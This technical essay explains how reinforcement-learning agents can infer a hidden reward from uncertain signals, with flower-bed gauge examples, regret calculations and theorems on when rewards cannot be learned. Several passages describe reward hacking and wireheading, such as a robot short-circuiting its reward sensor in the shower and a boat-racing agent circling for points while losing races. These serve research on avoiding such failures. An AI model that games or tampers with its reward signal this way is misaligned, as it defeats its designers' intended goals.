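# Inferring a hidden reward from uncertain observations, and learning which states reveal it

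## What does it mean for a reward to be hidden?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, called the agent, takes actions that change its environment, and the reward is a number that scores the result. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In most textbook problems it sees the reward after every action, so it can do more of whatever scored well.

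Outside textbooks, an agent often can't observe its reward. If a household robot spills water on the kitchen floor while its owner is at work, it has done something bad, but nobody is there to tell it. Some actions are still better than others, and the robot has to work out which from whatever evidence it gets. It therefore has to learn what the reward depends on and, at the same time, how far to trust the evidence.

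### States, policies and beliefs

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the ways the environment can be), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward rule. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86 now.

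An agent in an MDP sees exactly which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it doesn't. It gets observations that depend on the state without settling it, much as a robot in a maze sees a door that could be any of a dozen doors. The agent then needs a belief, meaning a probability distribution over everything it is uncertain about, given what it has done and seen so far. Bayes' rule gives the revision after each new observation:

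P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o)

Here h is a hypothesis and o is the observation. The new probability of h is its old probability multiplied by the probability of o if h is true, then divided by the overall probability of o. The probability of h therefore rises if o is more likely under h than it is overall, and falls if o is less likely.

If the agent knows how the environment works, its belief retains everything in its history that matters for choosing well, so the best policy can take the belief as its only input. Murphy calls it "wildly intractable" to compute this policy exactly, and practical systems approximate it.

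A belief can also be about facts that never change. For example, a player at a row of slot machines can see which machine is which, so no state is hidden, but the player doesn't know the payout rates. Each pull gives some information about one of them. Murphy points out that this too is technically a POMDP, with fixed parameters in place of a hidden state. Hidden rewards usually involve this kind of uncertainty.

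### The score that the usual theory takes for granted

In the slot-machine case, Murphy's belief update takes the reward just received as an input, along with the old belief, the new observation and the action. The same holds in ordinary POMDP theory. A typical formal treatment, *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025), sets up hidden states and a belief that follows Bayes' rule. It defines the reward as a function of the observation, so the agent always knows its reward even when it doesn't know its state.

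The problem changes when the agent does not receive its reward as an input. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, describe the contrast as one between a hidden state and a hidden reward. Mathematically, the distinction is less sharp, because an unknown reward rule can always be treated as an unchanging part of the hidden state, which makes the problem a POMDP again. The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* takes roughly this view. It lets the reward in a POMDP depend on the hidden state without the agent perceiving it, and treats an ordinary POMDP as the special case in which the observation includes the reward. The important difference is therefore whether the agent perceives the reward.

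A reward can stay hidden even when the state is visible. In the same essay, a robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. It can see the colour, size and position of every ball, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. Until it weighs a ball, it can see how it is filling the bins but can't tell whether it is sorting them perfectly or exactly backwards.

Judging such an agent takes a yardstick that doesn't rely on what the agent saw. The standard one is regret: the true reward the agent loses by comparison with an agent that knew the environment from the start. "True reward" here means the quantity by which the agent's behaviour is judged, whether or not the agent ever observes it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define the regret of a policy π in an environment μ as

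regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of G(π′, μ) − G(π, μ)

where G is the expected total of true reward over some stretch of time. Since the agent doesn't know μ, there are two common ways to sum up its regret in one number. Worst-case regret takes the largest value over all the environments the agent might be in. Bayesian regret takes the average, weighted by how probable each environment seemed at the outset. The worst-case version needs no prior probabilities. The Bayesian one does, and in exchange it gives credit for using prior knowledge well.

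Suppose we replace the hidden reward with the agent's current estimate of it, then apply the standard theory as if that estimate were an ordinary visible reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that this leaves the expected total reward unchanged but does not preserve Bayesian regret. Regret compares the agent with one that knows the environment, but after the replacement, that comparison agent would be scored as if it didn't. An agent with two equally likely hypotheses and no way to test them could then have zero regret while doing the wrong thing half the time. Regret must be calculated from the true reward to measure what the agent failed to learn.

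### Missing, distorted, or never shown

Researchers have studied three rather different situations under headings like "unobserved reward".

In some states, the agent may not see the reward. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) describe a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback and from sensors around the home. When the owner is out, or the robot is in a room that the sensors don't cover, it gets no feedback. Their framework adds a monitor, a process that determines when the agent sees the reward and that the agent may be able to influence. A revealing state is one in which the observed signal carries information about the true reward, such as when this robot is in the kitchen with its owner.

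An unseen reward is different from a reward of zero. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a simulated plant-watering robot that could ask to be watched. Each request reduced its reward by 0.2, but it saw its reward only when it asked. A version that recorded every unseen reward as zero kept asking throughout training. That makes sense, because it recorded 1 for watering a dry plant when it was watched and 0 when it wasn't. A version that learned to predict the unseen reward soon stopped asking and still watered the plants.

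The reward may instead be distorted, so that the agent always gets a number but in some states the number is wrong. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. They also cite a real case, an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets for a high score, while losing every race. Ordinary noise is a milder problem because random errors cancel out over many readings. Reward corruption is a systematic difference between observed and true reward, so the robot's average reading in the shower stays at the maximum no matter how many readings it takes.

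A reward can also be hidden because it never appears as a number, so the agent has to infer it from other signals. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart speaker that tries to give useful answers and receives only its user's own signals of pleasure or annoyance. These signals come without scores or fixed meanings, since people differ in how they show that they are pleased. The paper's other main example is a prosthetic arm learning to respond to its wearer's control signals. Both devices receive plenty of data after every action, but they aren't told which data indicate a good outcome.

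Real settings mix these situations. A home sensor can be out of range one day and faulty the next, and Parisi and colleagues allow for feedback that is both patchy and imperfect. The distinction is still useful because each situation calls for a different remedy: going where feedback is available, cross-checking it, or learning what it means.

### Two unknowns

One notation covers all of these. The first part describes how the true reward arises:

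P(r | s, a, θ)

This is the probability of true reward r when the agent takes action a in state s, if θ is correct. Each θ is a reward hypothesis, one candidate account of how the true reward depends on states and actions. The second part describes how the reward shows up:

P(o | r, s, a, φ)

Each observation model φ is one candidate account of how the true reward affects what the agent perceives. It assigns a probability to each signal o, given the true reward, the state and the action. The signal can be a number, a blank, a sensor reading, a sigh or a gesture.

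For the household robot, φ lists the states in which o equals r and those in which o is blank. For the robot in the shower, φ is what Everitt and colleagues call a corruption function. It changes every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged where the sensor works. For the smart speaker, φ gives the chance of a laugh or a groan after a helpful answer and after a useless one.

Research on learning from ungrounded feedback has gradually relaxed its assumptions about what φ has to include. Xie and colleagues assumed that once r is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or the action, which reduces the second formula above to P(o | r, φ). *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) let the feedback depend on the action as well. Later work let it vary from person to person, and *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes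 with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends that to tasks with many steps. Corruption in the shower depends on the state, so the general form keeps r, s and a, and particular problems can drop the variables they don't need.

An agent can also learn from several types of feedback together. *MAVRL* (2026) does this by assuming a single hidden reward and giving each type its own formula for how probable the feedback is under that reward. In the notation used here, there is one θ, and φ has a separate part for each type of feedback.

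The agent's belief is then a joint distribution over θ and φ, and over the state too if that is hidden. It has to be joint because a single observation is evidence about both θ and φ. A high reading in the shower could mean that standing in the shower is what the owner wants, or that water has got into the sensor. The reading alone raises the probability of both explanations, and the robot needs other information to favour one over the other.

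### A signal to maximise, or evidence to weigh

Two agents with the same sensors and beliefs can have different goals. One chooses the policy with the highest expected total of the observed signal. The other chooses the policy with the highest expected total of true reward, and uses the signal only to estimate that reward. They behave alike as long as the signal is accurate. In the shower, the first robot stays, while the second considers whether a reading taken there is evidence about the true reward.

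The idea goes back to two papers from 2011, both responding to the worry that a capable agent told to maximise a signal would find ways to produce the signal without the intended result. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed agents that start out not knowing what they should value. Such a value learner tries to maximise an unknown utility function (utility plays the part of true reward here) and treats its experience as evidence about which function that is. The designer doesn't have to write down the right function in advance, but now has the hard task of specifying what counts as evidence for it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the designer must specify how probable each candidate function is given each possible observation.

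Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from that model rather than directly from the observations. Hibbard gives the example of dogs whose happiness matters to Hibbard but who are out of sight. Hibbard is confident that they are in the kitchen and, since there is no noise, that they are resting. The judgement that they are reasonably happy rests on a mental model built from past observations.

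In a small formal example from Hibbard, three true-or-false variables run through a repeating cycle, with a 1% chance at each step of a jolt that breaks the pattern. The agent sees two of the variables and earns utility whenever its action matches the third, which it never sees. It can also overwrite its own readings with any values it likes. Hibbard proves that the agent won't do this once it has learned the right model, because its utility depends on the unseen variable and fake readings would make its guesses about that variable worse. It can't rely on old readings either, because jolts keep occurring, so it has a reason to keep observing.

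Hibbard states the limits of that reason. If the environment had no randomness, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation and would have no particular motive to keep its view clear. The argument relies on examples and doesn't cover a broad class of agents. The designer must also describe the valued thing well enough for the agent to find it in a model it hasn't yet built. For example, "John Smith is healthy" is useless as a goal if nothing in the learned model corresponds to John Smith.

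In the notation above, Hibbard's agent starts with θ more or less given and has to infer the state, while Dewey's agent has to infer θ itself. Neither escapes φ. An agent that is certain that the signal always equals the true reward will act exactly like one that maximises the signal, whatever its designers intended, because under that belief the two totals are the same number. Treating the signal as evidence only helps an agent that can entertain the thought that the evidence is bad. (Tampering, where the agent acts to change the evidence itself, raises further problems.)

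### The robot and the two beds

Much of the reasoning below uses a small example. Each day a robot waters one of two flower beds, A or B. Watering one bed gives a reward of 1, watering the other gives 0, and the valuable bed is always the same one. The robot never sees the reward, but it has a gauge that reads "A" or "B". The reading matches the valuable bed with an accuracy that may be high or low.

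The garden doesn't change from day to day, so there is only one state, and there are two actions. The reward hypothesis θ is either that bed A is the valuable one or that bed B is. The observation model φ describes the gauge's accuracy, which the robot may or may not know. This reward is of the kind that is never shown, and the signal about it can be wrong.

Even in this simple case, what the gauge implies about the reward depends on the robot's action. A reading of "A" suggests that the watering helped if the robot watered bed A that day, but that it wasted the water if it watered bed B. Neither reading is a higher score than the other, so the robot can use the gauge only as evidence about the hidden benefit, which is the only thing it has to maximise. Its regret grows by 1 with each day it spends at the wrong bed.

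## How does an agent update its beliefs about a reward it cannot see?

An agent that never sees its reward can still apply Bayes' rule if it has hypotheses about both what the signal means and what the reward depends on. It scores each pair of hypotheses, one θ and one φ, by how probable the pair makes the signals the agent received.

### The joint update

*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual rule for updating beliefs when the reward is visible. After each step, the agent multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probabilities of the next state and the received reward under that hypothesis. Hypotheses under which that reward was likely gain probability relative to the others.

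With a hidden reward, the agent has no r to put into the last factor. It has only the signal o, which could have followed any of several rewards. For each pair (θ, φ) it therefore adds up the possibilities:

P(o | s, a, θ, φ) = Σ_r P(o | r, s, a, φ) × P(r | s, a, θ)

Each term multiplies the chance that the action earned reward r by the chance that such a reward would show up as o, and the sum runs over every value the reward could have had. Multiplying these sums over all the steps t so far gives the joint posterior:

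P(θ, φ | history) ∝ P(θ, φ) × Π_t Σ_r P(o_t | r, s_t, a_t, φ) × P(r | s_t, a_t, θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The first term on the right is the prior, the probability of the pair before any evidence. The state transition probabilities don't appear because, if θ and φ don't affect how the environment moves, they are the same for every pair and cancel out. Multiplying the steps together also assumes that, once θ and φ are fixed, an error in one signal doesn't make an error in the next more likely, an assumption that causes trouble in practice.

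The same formula handles blank signals. If the household robot's owner is out, a blank has probability 1 whatever the reward was, so the sum is 1 for every θ and the belief about the reward does not change. If the owner is at home but speaks up only when annoyed, silence is more probable after good behaviour, so it counts as evidence about the reward.

The sum generally can't be written as a function of θ times a function of φ. So even if θ and φ start out independent in the agent's belief, they usually become correlated as signals arrive.

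### Reading the gauge

For the watering robot, θ and the choice of bed determine the reward, so only one term of the sum is left. Suppose first that the robot knows the gauge matches the valuable bed 80% of the time. A reading of "A" has probability 0.8 if bed A is the valuable one and 0.2 if bed B is, whichever bed the robot watered. If the robot starts at even odds, one "A" raises the probability that bed A is the valuable one to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80, and a second "A" raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94.

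Each "A" reading multiplies the odds on bed A by 4, and each "B" reading divides them by 4. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the odds for the same calculation, in a model of an animal choosing between two food patches. Each reading then adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the order of the readings makes no difference. In this model, the better patch can also switch between decisions with probability ε, which changes a probability p to p + ε − 2pε. If the valuable flower bed switched overnight one time in ten, the robot's 0.94 would fall to 0.85 by morning.

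Now suppose the robot doesn't know how good its gauge is. The gauge is either reliable, with accuracy 0.9, or inert, with accuracy 0.5, and the robot gives each an even chance. It has four combinations to keep track of:

| | At the start | After "A" | After "A", "A" | After "A", "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed A, reliable gauge | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Bed A, inert gauge | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
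| Bed B, reliable gauge | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Bed B, inert gauge | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Total for bed A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total for a reliable gauge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The first reading, "A", raises the probability of bed A to 0.70 but leaves the probability that the gauge is reliable at 0.50. When the beds are equally likely, both kinds of gauge produce an "A" half the time, so the reading isn't evidence for either kind. But it does link the two unknowns, because bed A now has probability 0.9 if the gauge is reliable and 0.5 if it is inert.

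The second reading is evidence about the gauge because a reliable gauge tends to agree with itself. Two readings match 82% of the time if the gauge is reliable and 50% of the time if it is inert. A match therefore raises the probability of a reliable gauge to 0.62, and a conflict lowers it to 0.26. After nine "A" readings and one "B", the robot would put 0.95 on a reliable gauge and 0.98 on bed A, without ever having seen a reward. (It gets this far only because it ruled out, from the start, a gauge that is consistently wrong.)

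An agent that ignores φ and gives the gauge its average accuracy, 0.7, gets the right answer after one reading, 0.70, but after two matching readings it gets 0.84 instead of 0.80. An agent that stores separate probabilities for the bed and the gauge, without the link between them, also gets 0.84. Both agents treat the second reading as independent evidence, but a gauge that was inert yesterday is still inert today.

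### Planning with the expected reward

Once it has a belief, the agent can replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history:

r̄(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) × E[r | s, a, θ]

This formula doesn't include the observation model because the probabilities of the θs already reflect it. After the 0.8 gauge reads "A" once, watering bed A is worth 0.8 and watering bed B is worth 0.2.

Standard theory can then take over, with the belief b as part of the state. The value of being in state s with belief b is

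V(s, b) = max over a of [ r̄(s, a) + γ × E V(s′, b′) ]

where γ is the discount factor and s′ and b′ are the next state and the next belief. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes this construction for an agent that doesn't know how its environment moves. Adding the history to the state produces a new decision process whose dynamics the agent does know, so in principle it can solve that process exactly. The solution is the best course of action relative to the agent's prior, which is no guarantee of anything if the prior is bad.

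Versions of the model for hidden states usually assume that the reward function is known. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a model in which the agent knows the reward function and learns the transition and observation functions together. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that the designer typically chooses the reward function. Extending the model to a hidden reward means adding θ to the unknowns and replacing the known reward with r̄.

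In the garden, the robot's choice of bed doesn't affect the next reading. The second term of the equation is therefore the same for both beds, so the robot should water the more probable one. When an action changes what the agent will see, the second term can outweigh the first, and an action with a low expected reward may be worth taking for the information.

The average of r̄ over all possible histories equals the expected true reward, so the substitution leaves every policy's expected total unchanged. The substitution does change Bayesian regret, and an example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows by how much. The agent starts in a state worth ½ and has two actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. It doesn't know which action is which, and every observation looks the same.

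Under the substitute, each step is worth ½ whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the essay's formulas give every policy an expected total of 5. An agent that knew the right action would collect 9.5 in true reward, so the learner's regret is 4.5. The informed agent's total under the substitute is also 5, so the regret is 0.

Some evidence reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. On its first day, before any readings, the robot with the 0.8 gauge earns 0.5 on average. An informed agent would water the right bed and earn 1, so the robot's regret is 0.5. If both are scored by the substitute after that day's reading, the informed agent gets 0.8 when the reading is correct and 0.2 when it isn't, which averages 0.68. The robot still averages 0.5, so its regret appears to be 0.18.

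The substitute measure can rank learners in the wrong order. A robot with a useless gauge would have zero regret on this measure forever, so it would look better than a robot with a working gauge, which has a regret of 0.18 on the first day alone. In true reward, the first robot loses half a point every day, while the second soon finds the right bed.

### Uncertain events

Published work has applied the same update to a closely related problem, in which reward depends on events that the agent can't detect reliably. Much of this work uses reward machines, which are diagrams of the stages of a task, with rules for which events move the agent to the next stage and what reward each move earns. For example, the agent might earn a reward of 1 for collecting coffee and then taking it to an office.

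Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through this task on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it fires, the probability that the agent has found coffee is only 0.65. Out of 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, 200 would be to a coffee cell, and the sensor would fire on 198 of them. It would also fire on 106 of the other 10,600 visits, so about a third of its detections would be false.

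The agent carries that 0.65 forward as a belief about which stage of the task it has reached. Its reward at each step is an expected value, the rise in the probability that it has finished the task minus the rise in the probability that it has failed. At the end of each attempt, it finds out for certain whether it finished or failed. It also has to learn the reward machine, which corresponds to θ, while its model of the sensors stays fixed.

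In most tests, this agent did about as well as one that had the correct reward machine from the start. An earlier method that ignored sensor noise did much worse as the noise increased. Accepting only detections above a confidence threshold was sensitive to the threshold chosen. When each detection was 80% likely to be right, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing.

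In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), the agent also revises its beliefs about the environment. It keeps a probability that each cell has each property, such as being a kitchen, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every sensor reading. A sensor that is equally likely to report a kitchen whether or not there is one leaves the probability unchanged, as the inert gauge did. The agent can see its rewards in this case, and it meanwhile looks for a reward machine that fits those it has received.

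They tested it on 75 floor plans, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to a kitchen. With belief updates, the agent found a suitable reward machine on all 75, and the median run learned the task in 40,100 to 48,900 training steps, depending on the sensor model. Without updates, the search for a machine took unreasonably long on 12 of the plans, and the median on the rest was 189,900 steps. These results assume a correct φ, because the simulated sensors always matched the agent's sensor model.

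The two kinds of learning depend on each other here too. Suppose the sensor falsely reports an obstacle on a route that earns the reward, and another route has a real obstacle and earns nothing. Both routes produce the same sequence of events, "coffee, obstacle, office", but different rewards, so no reward machine can account for both. Under a full joint posterior, this conflict would be evidence against the obstacle report. The cruder algorithm from Verginis and colleagues treats every property with a probability of at least 0.5 as true, searches for a machine that fits, and searches again whenever the agent's beliefs have shifted enough.

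### Counting the same evidence twice

Assuming that errors are independent is most harmful when an agent can look at the same thing repeatedly. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. The robot digs in a cell that it thinks has a 0.3 chance of containing gold. If it digs there again and treats the two digs as independent, its estimated probability of having gold rises to 0.51, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7^k. Whether the cell contains gold doesn't change between digs, so the correct probability is 0.3 however often the robot digs.

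In the experiments, agents acted on this false confidence. The mining robot kept digging in one cell to raise its belief that it had gold. A cleaning robot often stayed in the foyer and never entered the kitchen, because each moment in the foyer slightly raised its belief that the chores were already done. The most effective remedy was to train a neural network to predict the stage of the task from the whole history, so that it could learn which errors tend to occur together, but this training requires records labeled with the correct stage.

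Parac and colleagues use the simpler update and acknowledge the same flaw. In their coffee example, an agent that stands still for two more steps raises its belief from 0.65 to 0.96 without learning anything. They found that the flaw made little practical difference in their tasks. This is broadly consistent with Li and colleagues, who also saw the simple update do well in some environments. How much the flaw matters probably depends on whether an agent can get credit by staying where it is.

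### When the exact calculation is too big

A table can hold four combinations, but larger problems have far too many to list. If each of 100 state-action pairs could be worth either 0 or 1, there would be 2^100 reward hypotheses, about 10^30, before counting any observation models. Practical systems therefore approximate the posterior, which can leave the agent too confident or not confident enough.

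One approach is to approximate the posterior with a manageable number of hypotheses, drawn at random in proportion to their posterior probability. This can miss unlikely hypotheses, including ones under which the agent's plan would be a disaster. A hypothesis with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 draws. Drawing from the posterior can also be hard. The usual algorithms move from one hypothesis to another in small steps, so if two very different explanations fit the evidence equally well, the algorithm may stay near one of them and make the agent appear more certain of it than the evidence justifies.

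Parac and colleagues sample histories instead. They draw ten noise-free versions of each noisy record of an attempt, then search for a reward machine that fits as many of these as possible while staying simple. This search can treat a rare but genuine sequence of events as noise, so they add examples generated from the previous reward machine to preserve such sequences. The method returns a single best machine and doesn't measure how close the alternatives were.

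Particle methods update a set of sampled hypotheses, called particles, as each signal arrives. They copy the particles that predicted the signal well and drop those that predicted it badly. They suit problems like the one in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018), which approximates a joint posterior over hidden states and unknown model parameters and uses it to plan. Particle methods are particularly weak at inferring facts that never change, such as θ, because once the last copy of a hypothesis is gone, no later evidence can bring it back.

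In the garden, suppose bed A is the valuable one and the gauge is reliable, but its first three readings happen to be "B". The exact posterior for the true combination is then about 0.001. If the robot redraws 100 particles at this point, there is a 90% chance that none of them represents the truth. In that case, as "A" readings accumulate, the particles for "bed B, reliable gauge" disappear too, leaving only those for an inert gauge. The robot becomes certain that a reliable gauge is useless, and further readings can't help it choose a bed. An exact update would recover slowly. After ten "A" readings in a row, it would assign probability 0.59 to the true combination and 0.79 to bed A. Three wrong readings in a row are rare with this gauge, but losing the true hypothesis is much more common when a few hundred particles have to cover millions of hypotheses. Programmers often add small random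 changes to the particles to prevent this, which also adds some uncertainty that the evidence doesn't justify.

For large neural networks, a common choice is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The agent treats their disagreement as its uncertainty. This takes little compute and is often useful, but the spread between the networks isn't a posterior probability. They may disagree because of randomness in training, or agree because they share the same error. Shared errors are the worse problem when the reward is hidden. If every network is trained as though the gauge were always right, all of them will agree on the wrong bed when the gauge is wrong, and adding more networks won't change that. To represent uncertainty about the gauge, the ensemble needs members that differ in φ as well as in θ.

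## When can no amount of evidence reveal the reward?

No amount of evidence can distinguish two rewards that would produce exactly the same evidence. An agent facing such rewards can hold the right hypotheses, apply Bayes' rule correctly and collect evidence forever, and still never find out which behaviour is good.

### A gauge that may be backwards

The watering robot could learn from a gauge of unknown quality only because it had ruled out a gauge that is consistently wrong. Suppose it can't rule that out. The gauge is either reliable and matches the valuable bed 90% of the time, or inverted, perhaps because someone swapped two wires, and matches it 10% of the time. The robot starts out believing that the gauge is equally likely to be reliable or inverted, and that either bed is equally likely to be the valuable one.

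| | Chance of an "A" reading | At the start | After one "A" | After nine "A" and one "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed A, reliable gauge | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Bed A, inverted gauge | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Bed B, reliable gauge | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Bed B, inverted gauge | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total for bed A | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After ten readings, the two middle combinations are about 43 million times less likely than the outer two, so the robot is nearly certain that either bed A is valuable and the gauge works, or bed B is valuable and the gauge is backwards. It can't learn which from more readings, because both combinations give an "A" reading a probability of 0.9 and a "B" reading a probability of 0.1. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same number every day.

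The same thing happens whenever two pairs of hypotheses, (θ, φ) and (θ′, φ′), give equal probabilities to every signal the agent could receive, whatever it does:

P(θ, φ | history) / P(θ′, φ′ | history) = P(θ, φ) / P(θ′, φ′)

The ratio on the right contains only prior probabilities. If the robot had started 80% sure that its gauge was reliable, its belief in bed A would rise to 0.74 after one "A" reading and then approach but never exceed 0.80. That may be good enough to act on, but the 0.80 comes from the robot's assumption about the gauge, which no number of readings can check.

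Suppose the robot waters bed A on a fraction f of days. The readings look alike in the two remaining cases, so f is on average the same in both. The robot loses an average of 1 − f points per day if bed A is the valuable one and f points per day if bed B is. These losses add up to 1, so in at least one case the robot loses an average of at least half a point per day for as long as it runs.

The same symmetry arises in interaction-grounded learning, where a device such as the smart speaker has to work out what its user's reactions mean. An algorithm may sort the reactions into two groups without knowing which group means "good". *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* constructs two environments with opposite rewards to show that no learner can tell them apart without extra information. The paper's method narrows the reward to two opposite candidates, and needs a further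 assumption about how a baseline policy performs to choose between them.

Adding more sources of feedback doesn't help if they can all fail in the same way. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves a version of this for a learner that gets comparisons from several sources. The learner chooses between two actions, and a different one is slightly better in each of two possible worlds. Accurate feedback would favour the better action with probability ½ + Δ, but in both worlds every source favours each action with probability ½, so the feedback can't reveal which world the learner is in. If Δ is small enough, the total distortion stays within a fixed budget, and any learner still has regret that grows in proportion to that budget.

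### Rewards that leave no trace

Unlike the robot, the agent in an example from Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* has no signal at all. The example showed earlier how regret can vanish when a designer scores an agent by its own estimates. Kosoy originally used it to show that a hidden reward can be unlearnable even in a very forgiving environment.

The example has three states. From any of them, one action leads to the state worth 1 and the other to the state worth 0, and the two hypotheses differ only in which action leads to which state. Since every observation is the same, the agent never learns which state it has reached.

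In Kosoy's setup, the agent doesn't know how the environment moves between states. But the agent can't see the states, so their names don't matter, and we can name each state after the action that leads to it. The agent then knows the dynamics exactly but doesn't know which of two states carries the reward. Under either description, the two hypotheses have opposite best policies, and no experiment favours one hypothesis over the other.

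A more familiar kind of failure comes from mistakes that an agent can't undo. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent whose first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't know beforehand which action is which. In the paper, a class of problems is learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The class of heaven and hell problems isn't learnable because an agent in hell can't leave, even though it sees its reward. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, could correct its mistake at any step but doesn't know that it has made one.

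Kosoy distinguishes a reward that the agent doesn't perceive from one that it can't observe by any means. Someone in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa usually doesn't see the result, but people could measure it. Similarly, the robot that sorts gold and silver balls can weigh one. Kosoy compares the three-state example to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves identically whether or not it exists. Kosoy's remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on observable consequences, which the essay calls instrumental reward functions.

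I don't think designers can ignore wholly unobservable rewards, and neither does Kosoy, whose essay discusses a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by blocking bullets with its own body. The robot would sacrifice itself for the sake of what happens afterwards, when it can no longer observe anything. A theory that excludes unobservable rewards has trouble explaining why this could be the right choice. One option in the essay is to allow such rewards and give up the guarantee that the agent will learn. Another is to add an external advisor who steers the agent away from fatal mistakes. Kosoy thinks it plausible that this would preserve the guarantee, even if the rewards after the agent's death could be anything.

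### Corrupt rewards and their mirror images

So far the ambiguity has come from examples built to have it. Everitt and colleagues asked how widespread it is when an agent does receive a number in every state but the number may be wrong. Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, adds one part to an ordinary MDP. Alongside the true reward R(s), which lies between 0 and 1, each state has a corruption function C_s that turns the true reward into the observed one:

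R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

In the notation used here, R corresponds to θ and C to φ. Both stay fixed, but the agent knows only that they belong to some class of possibilities.

The first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof gives each world a mirror image:

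R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

Suppose a mirror world replaces each true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s), so that good states become bad ones, and replaces the corruption function C_s(x) with C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is then C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)). An agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way.

If the agent collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the highest total that any policy could get in the original world and m the lowest. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world. The best possible total in the mirror world is t − m, so the agent's regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m however the agent behaves, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Since M − m is the regret of the worst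 policy in the original world, choosing the original world where this gap is largest proves the theorem.

Suppose the household robot's sensor reads 1 when it showers and 0.7 when it bakes cakes. The shower may have short-circuited the sensor, so that showering is truly worth 0 and baking 0.7. Or showering may really be worth 1, while the sensor misreports baking, which is worth 0.3. The robot loses 0.7 per step if it showers in the first case or bakes in the second. If it splits its time evenly, it loses 0.35 per step in either case, half the maximum loss, and nothing it can observe will let it do better in both.

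Most of us would reasonably judge the short circuit far more likely, but that judgement uses knowledge about showers and sensors that the theorem deliberately leaves out. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because if any corruption function is possible, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. The theorem shows that a designer has to assume something about φ, and that an agent given only rewards can't supply that assumption.

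### A few bad sensors in an easy world

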